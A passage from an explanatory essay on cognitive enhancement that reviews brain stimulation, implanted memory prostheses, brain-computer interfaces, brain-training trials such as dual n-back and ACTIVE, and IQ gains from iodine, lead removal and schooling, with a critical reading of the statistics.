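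Cohen Kadosh later turned to random noise stimulation. In *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation* (2025), Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues trained 72 healthy young adults for 30 minutes a day over five days. Participants used an unfamiliar procedure to work out the answers to calculation problems, and memorised the answers to drill problems. A third of the participants received noise over the DLPFC, a third over the parietal cortex, and a third received sham stimulation.

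People who received noise over the DLPFC answered calculation problems faster than the sham group. Noise made almost no difference to their speed on drill problems, and noise over the parietal cortex had no reliable effect on either kind. Zacharopoulos and colleagues call this better learning, but their statistical model suggests something slightly different. If we number the days one to five, it predicts these average answering times for calculation problems:

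| | Sham | Noise over the DLPFC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 2.86 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 0.45 seconds |
| Day 5 | 1.67 seconds | 1.55 seconds | 0.12 seconds |

The stimulated group was faster from the first day. The sham group then closed most of the gap, although the narrowing was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Noise stimulation may have helped people grasp the procedure sooner, or only answer faster while the current was on. The table gives little reason to think it would leave them better at arithmetic after a month of practice. After enough sessions, ordinary rats likewise caught up with those that had extra NR2B.

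Before training, the researchers scanned each person's brain and measured how closely activity in the frontal and parietal regions rose and fell together. In the sham group, people with weaker connections between these regions did worse on calculation. Noise over the DLPFC helped mainly people with weaker connections, and brought them up to or beyond the level expected of people with stronger ones. This fits stochastic resonance, which can only help where signals are too weak. It is also another case of a treatment that helps people whose brains start in a less favourable state.

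The researchers expected noise to alter levels of GABA and glutamate in the stimulated region, but it did not do so reliably. Noise helped most when a person's GABA and frontoparietal connectivity had both fallen by the end of the week, and did harm when GABA had fallen but connectivity had risen. This pattern depends on a four-way statistical interaction in groups of 24, so it is best treated as a hypothesis to test. The researchers also found no evidence that noise improved working memory or executive function. In an earlier trial with 32 adults, summarised in *Probing Our Built-in Calculator*, noise also had no effect on tests of memory span or attention, and it sped up training only on difficult calculations.

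### Memory rhythms in older people

Some of the most impressive results from scalp stimulation come from Robert Reinhart's laboratory at Boston University. In 2019 Reinhart and John Nguyen tested people aged 60 to 76 on a working-memory task that required noticing whether a picture had changed. The researchers applied alternating current to the left frontal and temporal regions at the same time, tuned to each person's theta frequency. *Theta-gamma-coupling as predictor of working memory performance* reports that accuracy rose when the two currents were in step, and that after 25 minutes of stimulation the benefit lasted at least another 50 minutes. Stimulating one region alone, using an untuned frequency, or putting the two currents out of step did not produce the same benefit.

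In 2022 Shrey Grover, Reinhart and colleagues tested 150 people aged 65 to 88, who heard lists of 20 words and tried to recall them. They received 20 minutes of stimulation a day for four days. Stimulating the parietal cortex at a slow rhythm improved recall of the last words on the list, which people still hold in working memory. Stimulating the prefrontal cortex at a fast rhythm improved recall of the first words, which depend on longer-term memory. Both benefits were present a month later, and people who started with poorer memory gained more.

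A placebo response is an unlikely explanation, because it should not improve recall of the start of a list in the group given one rhythm and the end in the group given the other. But the current may only have restored memory lost with age, as zatolmilast may have in older adults.

Other laboratories have had mixed results. *Dual-site theta stimulation modulates connectivity, but not sequence memory in older adults*, published in April 2026, tested 30 minutes of theta stimulation applied to frontal and parietal regions. Activity in the two regions became more closely linked, as the theory predicts, but memory for sequences did not improve overall. The study was not a direct replication of the 2019 experiment, because it stimulated different regions and tested a different kind of memory. It does show that linking the activity of two regions more closely does not guarantee better memory.

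The evidence is thinner in young adults. In *Long-term effects of bifrontal transcranial alternating current stimulation on verbal working memory*, Raviv, Mashal and Meiron (2025) gave 15 people five daily sessions of theta stimulation and 15 others a sham. The stimulated group did no better immediately afterwards but did better four weeks later. The researchers had predicted both an immediate and a delayed improvement, and with groups this small, the delayed one could be due to chance. They also cite two experiments in which repeated sessions made memory worse. Ebrahimzadeh and Soltanian-Zadeh report a more favourable trial by Honma and Nomura (2026), in *Gamma tACS over the prefrontal and parietal cortices enhances episodic memory performance*, where 17 young adults who received a fast rhythm at two sites later got better at telling studied words from new ones.

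Temporal interference stimulation, a newer method, is meant to reach deeper regions without surgery. It sends two currents through the head at slightly different frequencies, such as 2,000 and 2,010 cycles a second, both too fast for neurons to follow. Where the currents cross, they combine into a signal that swells and fades ten times a second, which neurons can follow. *Modulation of cognitive and motor functions by temporal interference stimulation*, a meta-analysis from September 2026, gives an SMD of 0.29 on cognitive tests, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.48. This is encouraging for such a new method, though early tDCS studies also looked promising.

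### Electrodes near the hippocampus

Implanted electrodes avoid the loss of current in the scalp and skull, and they can record from nearby neurons. The volunteers in these studies are nearly always people with severe epilepsy. When drugs fail to control the seizures, surgeons may implant electrodes for a week or two to find where the seizures start, and some patients agree to do memory tests during their hospital stay.

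In 2012 Nanthia Suthana, Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported a study in which seven such patients played a video game, driving a taxi around a virtual town and learning where the shops were. While the patients learned some of the locations, the researchers stimulated the entorhinal region, which carries most of the cortex's signals into the hippocampus. The patients later reached those shops faster and by shorter routes than shops they had learned about without stimulation. Stimulating the hippocampus itself did not help.

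Four years later Joshua Jacobs and colleagues tried to extend the finding in 49 patients, using tests of memory for locations and for word lists. They delivered 50 pulses a second, as Suthana's group had, to the entorhinal region or the hippocampus while the patients were learning. Memory got worse on both tests, whichever region they stimulated.

The larger study deserves more weight, because a result from seven patients could easily be luck. One might also expect harm, since a strong regular pulse forces many neurons to fire together, whatever they were doing before. But the two groups may have stimulated different tissue. The entorhinal region contains both cell bodies and the bundle of fibres that runs to the hippocampus, and a difference of a few millimetres in electrode position could determine which receives most of the current.

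Ali Titiz, Suthana, Fried and colleagues followed up the second possibility in 2017. Researchers can produce LTP in rodents by stimulating those fibres in short bursts timed to the theta rhythm. Titiz and colleagues imitated this in 13 patients, using much weaker currents and electrodes a tenth of a millimetre wide. Stimulating the right entorhinal area during learning made patients better at recognising photographs of people they had seen and at rejecting similar ones they had not. In this case a detailed finding about synapses suggested a better way to stimulate the brain, but it was one small study in patients, and nobody measured whether LTP had occurred.

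### Stimulating only when memory is failing

All these experiments used open-loop stimulation, in which the current follows a schedule set in advance. The same pulse might help when the brain is poorly prepared to learn but interfere when it is working well. Youssef Ezzyat, Michael Kahana and colleagues reported evidence of this in 2017. A year later they tested 25 epilepsy patients with closed-loop stimulation, in which brain activity at that moment determines when the current flows or what pattern it takes.

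The patients first studied lists of 12 words without stimulation, while electrodes recorded activity across the brain. For each word, a computer measured the strength of the activity at each electrode in several frequency bands. It then used a standard statistical method, logistic regression, to find which patterns preceded successful recall:

probability of recall = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

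Each x is the strength of one frequency band at one electrode, and the computer set the weights, b, to best fit that patient's successes and failures. In later sessions, it applied the formula as each new word appeared and delivered half a second of stimulation only if the predicted probability was below one half.

Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, made patients about 15% more likely to recall a word than when they studied lists without stimulation. For a patient who normally remembers four words out of 12, that is roughly 0.6 more words per list. Stimulation elsewhere did not help. In 2023 Kahana's group reported a 19% gain from the same approach in eight patients with traumatic brain injuries.

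This method needs little theory. The formula does not explain why a given pattern is good for memory, and the researchers did not need to know, because they could aim for the patient's own good moments, much as a doctor treating a deficit can aim for the state of a healthy brain. Healthy people also have good and bad moments, so a device of this kind could in principle raise their average performance, which would count as enhancement in the demanding sense.

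The target also limits the possible gain. Suppose someone remembers 50% of the words they see at good moments and 20% at bad moments. If good and bad moments are equally common, they remember 35% on average. A perfect device that turned every bad moment into a good one would raise this to 50%, which would be an excellent result. To raise it further, the designers would need to identify a state better than the person's best, and the recordings contain no examples of one.

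Fried's group has applied closed-loop stimulation during sleep, when the brain strengthens recent memories. In 2023 Maya Geva-Sagiv and colleagues timed pulses in the prefrontal cortex to the active phase of slow waves near the hippocampus. Neurons across the brain fired more closely in step with those waves, and patients recognised pictures more accurately the next morning. The researchers used knowledge of how sleep supports memory to decide when to stimulate, so their system is a better example than Ezzyat's of understanding leading to improvement. It too has been tried only in a small group of patients with epilepsy.

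### A memory prosthesis

Ezzyat's system controls the timing of stimulation, but its pulses carry no information about the word being learned. Robert Hampson, Dong Song, Theodore Berger and colleagues have tried to deliver a signal closer to the memory itself. In their 2018 experiment, epilepsy patients saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. Fine electrodes recorded individual neurons in two parts of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. Signals normally pass from CA3 to CA1, and the researchers built a model for each patient that used the firing of CA3 neurons to predict how CA1 neurons fired when a memory formed successfully.

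On later trials, while a new picture was on the screen, the model used activity in CA3 to calculate how CA1 should fire, and the electrodes stimulated CA1 in that pattern. Patients' short-term memory for the pictures improved by 37%, and their performance on a later recognition test improved by 35%. These are relative improvements in a small group of patients, many of whom already had poor memory, so a typical person would not necessarily remember a third more.

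The next version tested whether a fixed pattern of stimulation could represent a category of picture, such as animals or tools. In 2024, Brent Roeder and colleagues reported results from 14 adults with epilepsy. They derived a pattern for each category from a patient's earlier recordings and delivered it while the patient looked at a picture from that category. Memory changed significantly in 22% of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by nearly two to one. The stimulation had no clear effect in most combinations and made memory worse in roughly 7%.

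Nearly all the improvement occurred in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. In that group, improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one. This is encouraging for treating memory loss but much less so for enhancing normal memory, because patients with intact memory gained little even when stimulated with patterns taken from their own hippocampus.

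### Brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces have produced much larger benefits, mostly by recording brain activity instead of stimulating the brain. A person who can no longer speak may still have normal activity in the part of the cortex that controls the lips, tongue and jaw. Surgeons place grids of tiny electrodes there, and the person tries to say sentences shown on a screen. A neural network learns which patterns of firing go with which speech sounds, and a language model turns the likely sounds into likely words.

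In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) could communicate in this way at 62 words a minute. The system got about a quarter of her words wrong when its vocabulary was 125,000 words. A year later Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported 97.5% accuracy with a vocabulary of the same size, in a man with ALS who later used the system for everyday conversation. People with paralysis have used other interfaces to control cursors and robotic arms. In 2023 Henri Lorach and colleagues described a man with a spinal cord injury who walked with the help of a device that detected his intended movements and stimulated his spinal cord below the injury.

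These systems work without a full account of how the brain produces speech or movement. The designers know which sentence the person was trying to say, so a computer can learn from thousands of examples to match brain activity to the intended words. Cognitive enhancement has no equivalent training data, because nobody can supply examples of a healthy person thinking better than they are able to.

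Even the best speech interfaces are slower than ordinary conversation, which runs at about 160 words a minute, so a healthy person would gain nothing from one. An implant might eventually let healthy people operate a computer faster than they can with their hands, but like a better keyboard, it would improve only their access to an external tool. As of 2026, no trial has shown that a brain-computer interface improves cognition in healthy people. Researchers have hardly been able to test this, because the surgery risks bleeding and infection, which is hard to justify in someone who is well.

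## Brain training and the limits of plasticity

The adult brain is plastic, meaning that it changes with practice, and practice carries none of the risks of surgery. Companies promise that their computer exercises will improve memory, attention and problem-solving, and researchers have tried such exercises on many thousands of healthy people. People with good working memory tend to have high fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on what they already know. The case for the exercises is that if practice can enlarge working memory, it should also improve reasoning.

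### Two gaps in the argument

*No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* (Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, 2013) cited estimates that working memory capacity and fluid intelligence share about half their variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. If working memory caused all of that correlation, raising working memory capacity by one standard deviation would raise reasoning by 0.7 of a standard deviation, or about 10 IQ points. No drug has produced a gain close to that in rested adults.

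But a correlation does not show that working memory causes better reasoning. A third ability, such as sustained attention, could raise scores on both kinds of test, in which case a larger working memory would not improve reasoning. The influence could also run the other way, since people who reason well may spot patterns that make a list easier to remember. Even if working memory does matter for reasoning, Redick and colleagues point out that training must improve the processes the two abilities share. Because half of the variance is not shared, working memory could improve without any effect on reasoning.

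The argument also assumes that better scores on a memory exercise mean greater memory capacity. People may instead have learned a trick that works only on that exercise, such as grouping digits into familiar dates.

### Dual n-back

The best-known exercise is dual n-back. Every three seconds a square appears in one of eight positions on a screen while a voice speaks a letter. The player presses one key if the square is where it was n steps earlier, another if the letter is the same as n steps earlier, and both if both match. With n set to 2, a sequence might run like this:

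| Step | Square | Letter | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left | K | None |
| 2 | Bottom right | T | None |
| 3 | Top left | R | Square (same as step 1) |
| 4 | Middle left | T | Letter (same as step 2) |
| 5 | Top left | R | Both (same as step 3) |
| 6 | Top left | K | None |

At step 6 the square is in the same place as at step 5, but the player has to compare it with step 4. To play well, the player must remember the last two pairs, check the new pair against the older one, then drop the older one and start again three seconds later. In the usual training version, n goes up after a block of trials with few mistakes and down after a block with many, so the task stays hard however good the player becomes.

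*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues, 2008) reported that this exercise improved reasoning. Healthy young adults trained for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. Before and after training, they solved matrix puzzles, in which a person works out which shape is missing from a patterned grid of abstract shapes. Each trained group had a control group that took the tests but did no training. Trained people improved more on the puzzles than the controls did, and those who trained for more days improved more. Training accounted for 7% of the variation in final scores, according to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*. That is roughly an SMD of 0.5. A gain of that size from a few weeks of a computer game would far exceed any achieved with stimulants, and the result attracted wide attention.

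Redick and colleagues found that the result came from four small experiments, some with as few as seven or eight people in a group. The people who trained for 8 days took a different puzzle test from the others. The rest all took the same test, but those who trained for 12 or 17 days had 10 minutes to complete it and those who trained for 19 days had 20. The apparent benefit of longer training could therefore reflect differences between the tests. Taken separately, the 8-day and 12-day experiments showed no significant gain in reasoning.

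Jaeggi's group ran a larger experiment in 2010, with 25 people on dual n-back and 43 untrained controls. On one matrix test, the trained group improved by 0.98 standard deviations and the controls by 0.10. On a second test of the same kind, the gains were 0.49 and 0.29, and the difference between the groups was not significant. If reasoning itself had improved by almost a standard deviation, the trained group should have clearly improved more than the controls on both tests.

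### What the control group does in the meantime

People usually score higher the second time they take a reasoning test, so a training study needs a control group to measure that improvement. An untrained control group does this, but it does not account for the other effects of taking part in training. Someone who has spent ten hours on a demanding exercise and expects it to work may try harder on the final test. An active control group spends the same hours on another demanding task that should not affect working memory.

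Suppose trained people gain 5 points on a test, 2 from having seen it before, 2 from extra effort and 1 from better reasoning. The training seems to add 3 points when the comparison is with untrained controls, who gain 2, but it adds only 1 when the comparison is with active controls, who gain 4.

Redick and colleagues used both kinds of control. Twenty-four young adults did 20 sessions of dual n-back, and 20 did no training. Another 29 did 20 sessions of visual search, in which they looked for a letter F among Es and Ts and reported which way it faced. Like n-back, the search task got harder as people improved, and earlier studies of more than 500 people found that skill at visual search was unrelated to working memory. Everyone took 17 tests of reasoning, multitasking, working memory, knowledge and speed at the start, halfway through and at the end.

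Both training groups got better at what they practised. Neither improved more than the untrained group on the 17 tests. The dual n-back players did no better on two other tests of working memory, so there was no near transfer either. Three of the reasoning tests were too easy to be informative, but removing them did not change the result. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized benefit, though it could easily have missed an SMD of 0.1 or 0.2.

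When asked whether the training had changed how they went about their daily activities, 10 of the 23 players who answered said it had, compared with 5 of 49 people in the other two groups. One player mentioned focusing better in class, and another mentioned memorising orders at work. The players' test scores did not show such improvements, so users' reports of benefit are poor evidence that a training programme works, as they were for stimulants.

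The best player, who reached an n of 10, reported grouping items in threes and picturing each letter inside its square. Both are tricks for dual n-back rather than gains in capacity. Across the group, however, players' reported strategies did not predict how well they did, so strategy may explain this player's score better than it explains the average improvement.

Other laboratories got similar results. Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, compared 20 sessions of dual n-back with 20 sessions of tracking moving objects. Six months later, people were still better at the exercise they had practiced, but they did no better than untrained controls on any other test. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* also found no transfer after six weeks of online training in people aged 18 to 40, compared with both trained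 and untrained control groups. *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* tested analogies because there were specific reasons to think that solving them depends on working memory. Training improved people's working memory but did not make them better at solving analogies.

### Pooling the trials

Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme pooled the early trials, and in 2016 they and Redick repeated the exercise with 87 studies. They separated the trials by type of control group:

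| Far transfer, as an SMD | Active controls | Untrained controls |
|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning, early trials | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 2016 analysis, all working-memory training | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2016 analysis, n-back training | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Two later meta-analyses found that active and untrained controls improved by about the same amount. One used 34 earlier meta-analyses, and the other used 42 studies that had included both kinds of control group. Effort and expectation may therefore explain less of the benefit in the right-hand column than they seem to. Perhaps expectation has little effect on these tests, and the trials with untrained controls differ in some other way that inflates their results. Or perhaps the usual active tasks are poor placebos. Redick's dual n-back players, for example, were more likely than the visual searchers to think that their memory and intelligence had improved,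 so the two groups did not have the same expectations.

The practical conclusion is much the same whichever explanation is right. Even the higher estimate for n-back, 0.26, is only about 4 points on an IQ scale, and 0.15 is about 2. These are gains on particular tests, and nobody has shown that they carry over to study or work.

Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues pooled the meta-analyses, covering several kinds of cognitive training. They found near transfer, though its size varied with the kind of people who trained. Far transfer was small at best, and zero after they corrected for placebo effects and unpublished studies. The true variation between studies was also zero, so chance could account for the remaining differences in their results.

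That second zero matters because defenders of brain training often say that it works for the right people or with the right programme. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive Training*, answer that results from trials of a useless treatment will also vary through sampling error, so researchers should check that there is real variation before trying to explain it. Despite this result, some individuals could still gain while others in the same trial lose, as seems to happen with dopamine drugs. But the dopamine theory, which animal experiments supported, gave a reason to expect that pattern, and there is no comparable reason to expect practice to make anyone's reasoning worse.

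### Eleven thousand television viewers

Most of these trials were small. In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues published one with 11,430 people recruited from the audience of a British science programme. The Hospitalist reported that 4,678 of them practised six tasks that stressed reasoning, planning and problem-solving. Another 4,014 practised six tasks involving short-term memory, attention, spatial judgement and mathematics, which is closer to what companies sell. The 2,738 people in the control group used the internet to answer questions.

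After six weeks, people had improved at the tasks they practised. On separate tests of general ability, all three groups improved by 0.01 to 0.22 standard deviations, and the control group improved slightly more than the others on two measures, according to The Hospitalist. People who did more sessions did not gain more.

With groups this large, chance typically produces an SMD of only about 0.02, so even a benefit of 0.1 should have been obvious. But the trial had weaknesses. The three groups started out equal in size, but more of the controls dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually motivated. Six weeks of practice at home is also a light regime, though many customers would do no more.

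Longer use does not appear to help. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training* (Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer, 2019) surveyed 60,222 people and found that users of brain-training programs had no advantage in working memory, reasoning or verbal ability. A survey is weaker evidence than a trial, since people may take up brain training because they are worried about their memory. But *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* describes a three-month trial in which 103 healthy older adults used either a commercial app or an active control. Those who used the app improved only at its exercises.

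### Plasticity without transfer

Training can still change the brain. *Intensive working memory training produces functional changes in large scale frontoparietal networks* (2016) reports that, after 20 sessions of dual n-back, activity had changed in networks used for working memory and reasoning. *Task complexity and location specific changes of cortical thickness* reports structural changes after another working-memory programme. Participants in that study also got better at recalling digits backwards, which is near transfer, but not at other tests of executive function. A change on a brain scan after training is therefore not evidence that the training made anyone smarter.

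What neuroscientists know about synapses gave little reason to expect brain training to improve unrelated abilities. Long-term potentiation strengthens the synapses in use and mostly leaves others unchanged. If practice works through similar changes, it should help with another task only as far as that task uses the same circuits in the same way. The results roughly follow this pattern. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes effects that shrink from about 0.8 to 0.3 and then to less than 0.1 as the tests become less like the training. Plasticity was a good reason to believe that adults can learn dual n-back, a working memory task, but the belief that learning it would improve reasoning depended on the correlation between working memory capacity and fluid intelligence.

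### The ACTIVE trial

The best evidence for brain training comes from older people. In 1998 and 1999 the ACTIVE trial (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly) enrolled 2,802 Americans aged 65 or over who lived independently and had no serious cognitive problems. Researchers randomly assigned about 700 to each of four groups. One learned techniques for memorising words and stories, one practised reasoning about patterns in a series, one did computer exercises in visual speed, and one had no training.

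In the simplest speed exercise, a car or a truck flashes on the screen and the person says which it was. Harder versions add more to look at, and the score is the shortest display at which the person is right 75% of the time (*Does Cognitive Training Reduce Falls across Ten Years?*). Each kind of training took up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. The researchers randomly chose some of the people who had completed at least eight sessions for booster training, which was up to four more sessions after 11 months and another four after 35 months.

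The training improved the abilities it targeted. Immediately afterwards, 87% of the speed group, 74% of the reasoning group and 26% of the memory group had reliably improved in the ability they trained, and the speed and reasoning groups kept an advantage in those abilities for ten years. Researchers later reported wider benefits, mostly from speed training. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* lists 48% fewer at-fault car crashes among trained drivers and 31% fewer falls among people at high risk of falling. If real, these benefits are examples of far transfer. But researchers have published so many analyses of ACTIVE that some are bound to have produced false positives.

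The most striking claim is that, after ten years, the speed group developed dementia at a rate 29% lower than the controls (hazard ratio 0.71, interval 0.50 to 0.998; *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population*). In February 2026, Coe, Miller and colleagues extended the follow-up to 20 years by searching the records of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, for dementia diagnoses in 2,021 of the participants (*Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*).

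| Group | Diagnosed with dementia | Hazard ratio against controls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 239 of 491 (49%) | – |
| Memory | 231 of 516 (45%) | 0.85 (0.70 to 1.02) |
| Reasoning | 223 of 502 (44%) | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) |
| Speed, everyone | 223 of 512 (44%) | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| Speed, with boosters | 105 of 264 (40%) | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) |
| Speed, eligible but without boosters | 92 of 201 (46%) | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.27) |

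The headlines reported the result in the fifth row. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence Up To 20 Years* (2026) reported that people who did the speed training and the follow-up sessions were less likely to be diagnosed with dementia. NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* is worded more carefully. Dementia becomes roughly twice as common with every five years of age, so a 25% lower rate is about what one would see in people two years younger.

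The evidence for even that delay is fragile. The speed group as a whole did not differ significantly from the controls, and its result was almost identical to those of the memory and reasoning groups. Those two groups are useful active controls because they had the same number of sessions and the same social contact. Among people assigned booster sessions, 40% of the speed group later received a diagnosis, compared with 45% in each of the other two groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

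Comparing the boosted group with the controls is also not quite fair, because only people who had attended at least eight sessions could be assigned boosters, and they may have been healthier to begin with. Across the three kinds of training, 52% of those who did not qualify were later diagnosed, against 43% of those who did. The fairest test compares people in the speed group who qualified and were randomly assigned either boosters or none. The hazard ratio is 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.00, which is on the border of statistical significance. Coe and colleagues say they left boosters out of their preregistered plan by mistake, and that boosters had been part of the trial's design from the start. One of the researchers, Karlene Ball, owns stock in the company that sells the speed exercise.

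There are also reasons to take the result seriously. Doctors uninvolved in the trial made the diagnoses, and a placebo response is unlikely to last for 20 years. In the ten-year analysis, people who had done more speed sessions had a lower risk, although both analyses follow the same participants and so are not independent replications. Coe and colleagues suggest that speed training succeeded because it got harder as people improved and relied on practice rather than taught strategies. Dual n-back has both features and has not produced far transfer in young adults, so if speed training does delay dementia, something else about it probably matters. Such an effect two decades after at most 23 hours of practice would also be remarkable. Another trial of speed training with boosters would be well worth running, since a cheap exercise that delayed dementia by two years would be among the most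 valuable treatments in medicine.

Delaying dementia would still be protection against decline. A person who develops dementia at 84 instead of 82 keeps a normal level of ability for longer but does not rise above it. ACTIVE did establish enhancement in healthy people, measured against their own earlier scores, but only in the abilities they had practised. Ordinary schooling has a much better record of raising scores on intelligence tests, but it takes years.

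## Iodine, schooling and embryo selection: gains that needed little brain science

The largest recorded gains in intelligence came from better diets and from schooling, and most of the people responsible had other aims or knew little about the brain.

### Iodine and lead

Doctors in the Alps had long known of valleys where many people had a goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland in the neck. Some children there grew up with cretinism, a combination of severe intellectual disability, stunted growth and often deafness. Burnt sponge was an old remedy for goitre. In 1820 the Geneva physician Jean-François Coindet guessed that it worked because it contained iodine, and treated goitres with iodine itself. In the 1850s Adolphe Chatin reported that the water and soil of affected regions contained little iodine, and in 1895 Eugen Baumann found iodine in the thyroid. From 1917 David Marine and Oliver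 Kimball gave iodine to schoolgirls in Akron, Ohio. About a fifth of the untreated girls developed goitres, and almost none of the treated girls did.

The best evidence about iodine's effect on the brain came from a trial that began in Papua New Guinea in 1966. Researchers injected some women with iodised oil and others with salt water. Cretinism became rare among the children of the women given iodine, and nearly all of those children who had it were conceived before the injection.

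That timing fits what the thyroid does. It uses iodine to make hormones that switch on genes in the developing brain. Those genes control how neurons move into position, grow branches and acquire the fatty insulation that speeds their signals. In the first months of pregnancy, a fetus depends on its mother's thyroid hormone. If she is severely short of iodine, much of the damage is permanent, even if the child gets iodine later.

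American companies began selling iodised salt in 1924 to prevent goitre. Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, used military records to estimate its effect on intelligence. They identified iodine-poor districts from doctors' records of goitre among men drafted in the First World War. In the Second World War, the army tended to send recruits with high test scores to its air force. Among men born after 1924, the share from goitre districts who were sent to the air force rose relative to the share from districts that had always had enough iodine, as would be expected if iodine raised intelligence. Feyrer and colleagues estimated a gain of about 15 IQ points in the most deficient quarter of the population. If nobody else gained, that would have raised the national average by nearly 4 points.

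The figure of 15 is uncertain because it comes from where the army sent the men, not from their individual test scores. It depends on how strictly the army sorted recruits by score, and anything else that improved in the goitre districts during those years would inflate it. In *When It Rains It Pours*, Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues compared people exposed to iodised salt in the womb with slightly older people, in states with more and less iodine deficiency. Income rose by 11%, mainly because young women did better. This makes a real benefit more likely but does not show how many IQ points people gained. Iodised salt also did some harm. Deaths from thyroid disease jumped just after it arrived, mostly among older people, whose thyroids had adapted to scarce iodine.

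Iodine does not seem to help people who already have enough. In 2017 Sueppong Gowachirapant and colleagues reported a randomised trial of iodine in pregnant women in Bangalore and Bangkok who were at most mildly deficient. At five or six, the children of women who took iodine scored no better than the others. So iodine prevents an injury, and a child who avoids that injury ends up within the ordinary healthy range.

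The same is true of removing lead, which damages developing brains in several ways, including by blocking NMDA receptors. Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children in 2005 and found that IQ was about 4 points lower at a blood level of 10 micrograms per decilitre than at 2.4, after adjusting for differences such as the mother's IQ. The average level in American children fell from around 15 in the late 1970s to under 2 by the early 2000s, so removing lead from petrol, paint and food cans may have saved the average child about 5 IQ points. American regulators first required unleaded petrol partly because lead is toxic and partly because it ruins catalytic converters. Bostrom (2006) remarks in *Converging Cognitive Enhancements* that one might call removing such poisons prevention or therapy instead of enhancement.

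### An extra year of school

Schooling is meant to make healthy children more capable, so it comes closer to enhancement in the demanding sense. People with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests, but this is weak evidence that schooling raises scores, because children who score well also tend to stay at school longer. To isolate the effect of schooling, researchers need cases where something other than ability determined how much of it a person got.

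Norway created a natural experiment in the 1960s when it lengthened compulsory schooling by two years. Municipalities made the change at different times, so men of the same age had to complete different amounts of school depending on where they lived, and all later took an intelligence test for military service. Many would have stayed in school anyway, so Brinch and Galloway in effect divided the change in average scores by the change in average schooling. They found that each additional year raised IQ by 3.7 points. To use invented numbers, a reform that added an average of 0.2 years of schooling and 0.74 IQ points would give that result. The method assumes that the reform affected scores only by keeping people in school.

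School-entry dates provide another way to measure the effect of schooling. If the cutoff is 1 January, children born on 31 December and 2 January are almost the same age, but one is a school year ahead. Cahan and Cohen used the cutoff in Israel to study more than 12,000 children aged about 10 to 12. Schooling improved scores on all 12 of their tests, and a year of school made about twice as much difference as a year of age.

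Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people:

| Who the studies compared | People | IQ points per extra year | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with equal earlier scores but different amounts of schooling | 51,645 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| People before and after a change in the law on compulsory schooling | 456,963 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
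| Children on either side of a school-entry date | 107,204 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The bottom row deserves the least weight. Those studies tested children who were still at school, often on reading, arithmetic and other things they had just been taught. On other kinds of test the gain was 3.8 points, and nobody had checked whether it lasted into adulthood. In the top row, an imperfect early test cannot fully adjust for how bright the children already were, so some of the 1.2 points may not be due to school. The law changes probably give the best guide, and suggest a lasting gain of one or two points per year of schooling. That gain was no smaller in people tested at around 70 than in 18-year-olds, although the gain in the top row shrank with age.

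Nobody knows whether the gains add up over many years of school, so it would be wrong to multiply 2 points by 12 years. The laws also mainly affected people who would otherwise have left school early, so someone deciding whether to begin a doctorate may gain less.

A year of school contains roughly 900 hours of lessons, whereas a typical course of dual n-back takes about ten. N-back's 2-point gain on reasoning tests therefore appears larger per hour, but it was measured soon after practice, in trials where the benefit may be partly an artefact. The effects of schooling are still detectable decades later and on a much wider range of tests.

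### General ability or many skills?

Schooling might raise test scores by improving the general ability that all mental tests partly reflect, or by teaching many separate skills. If it improved general ability, scores should rise most on the tests that reflect that ability best. Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary tested this in 2015 on data from about a thousand Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a set of tests at about 70. The results best fitted the explanation that schooling had improved particular skills directly, without affecting general ability.

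That finding came from one group of people, all born in the same year. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not settle the question with their larger collection because most of the studies reported single tests, but they found gains on every broad type of test. In the studies of law changes, scores on tests of reasoning, memory and speed rose by 2.3 points per year of school. Scores on tests that depend on knowledge, such as vocabulary, rose by 1.0, though the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. So pupils do not seem merely to have memorised more facts.

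Bostrom describes much of what schools teach as "mental software", such as rules of arithmetic that save people from memorising tables. Someone who learns enough of it will solve more problems even if the brain's basic speed and capacity stay the same. On that view, school resembles brain training in improving what people practise, but the skills practised at school are useful in far more situations. Researchers have not yet shown that the extra IQ points themselves, rather than the other things people gain from staying at school, lead to better jobs or health.

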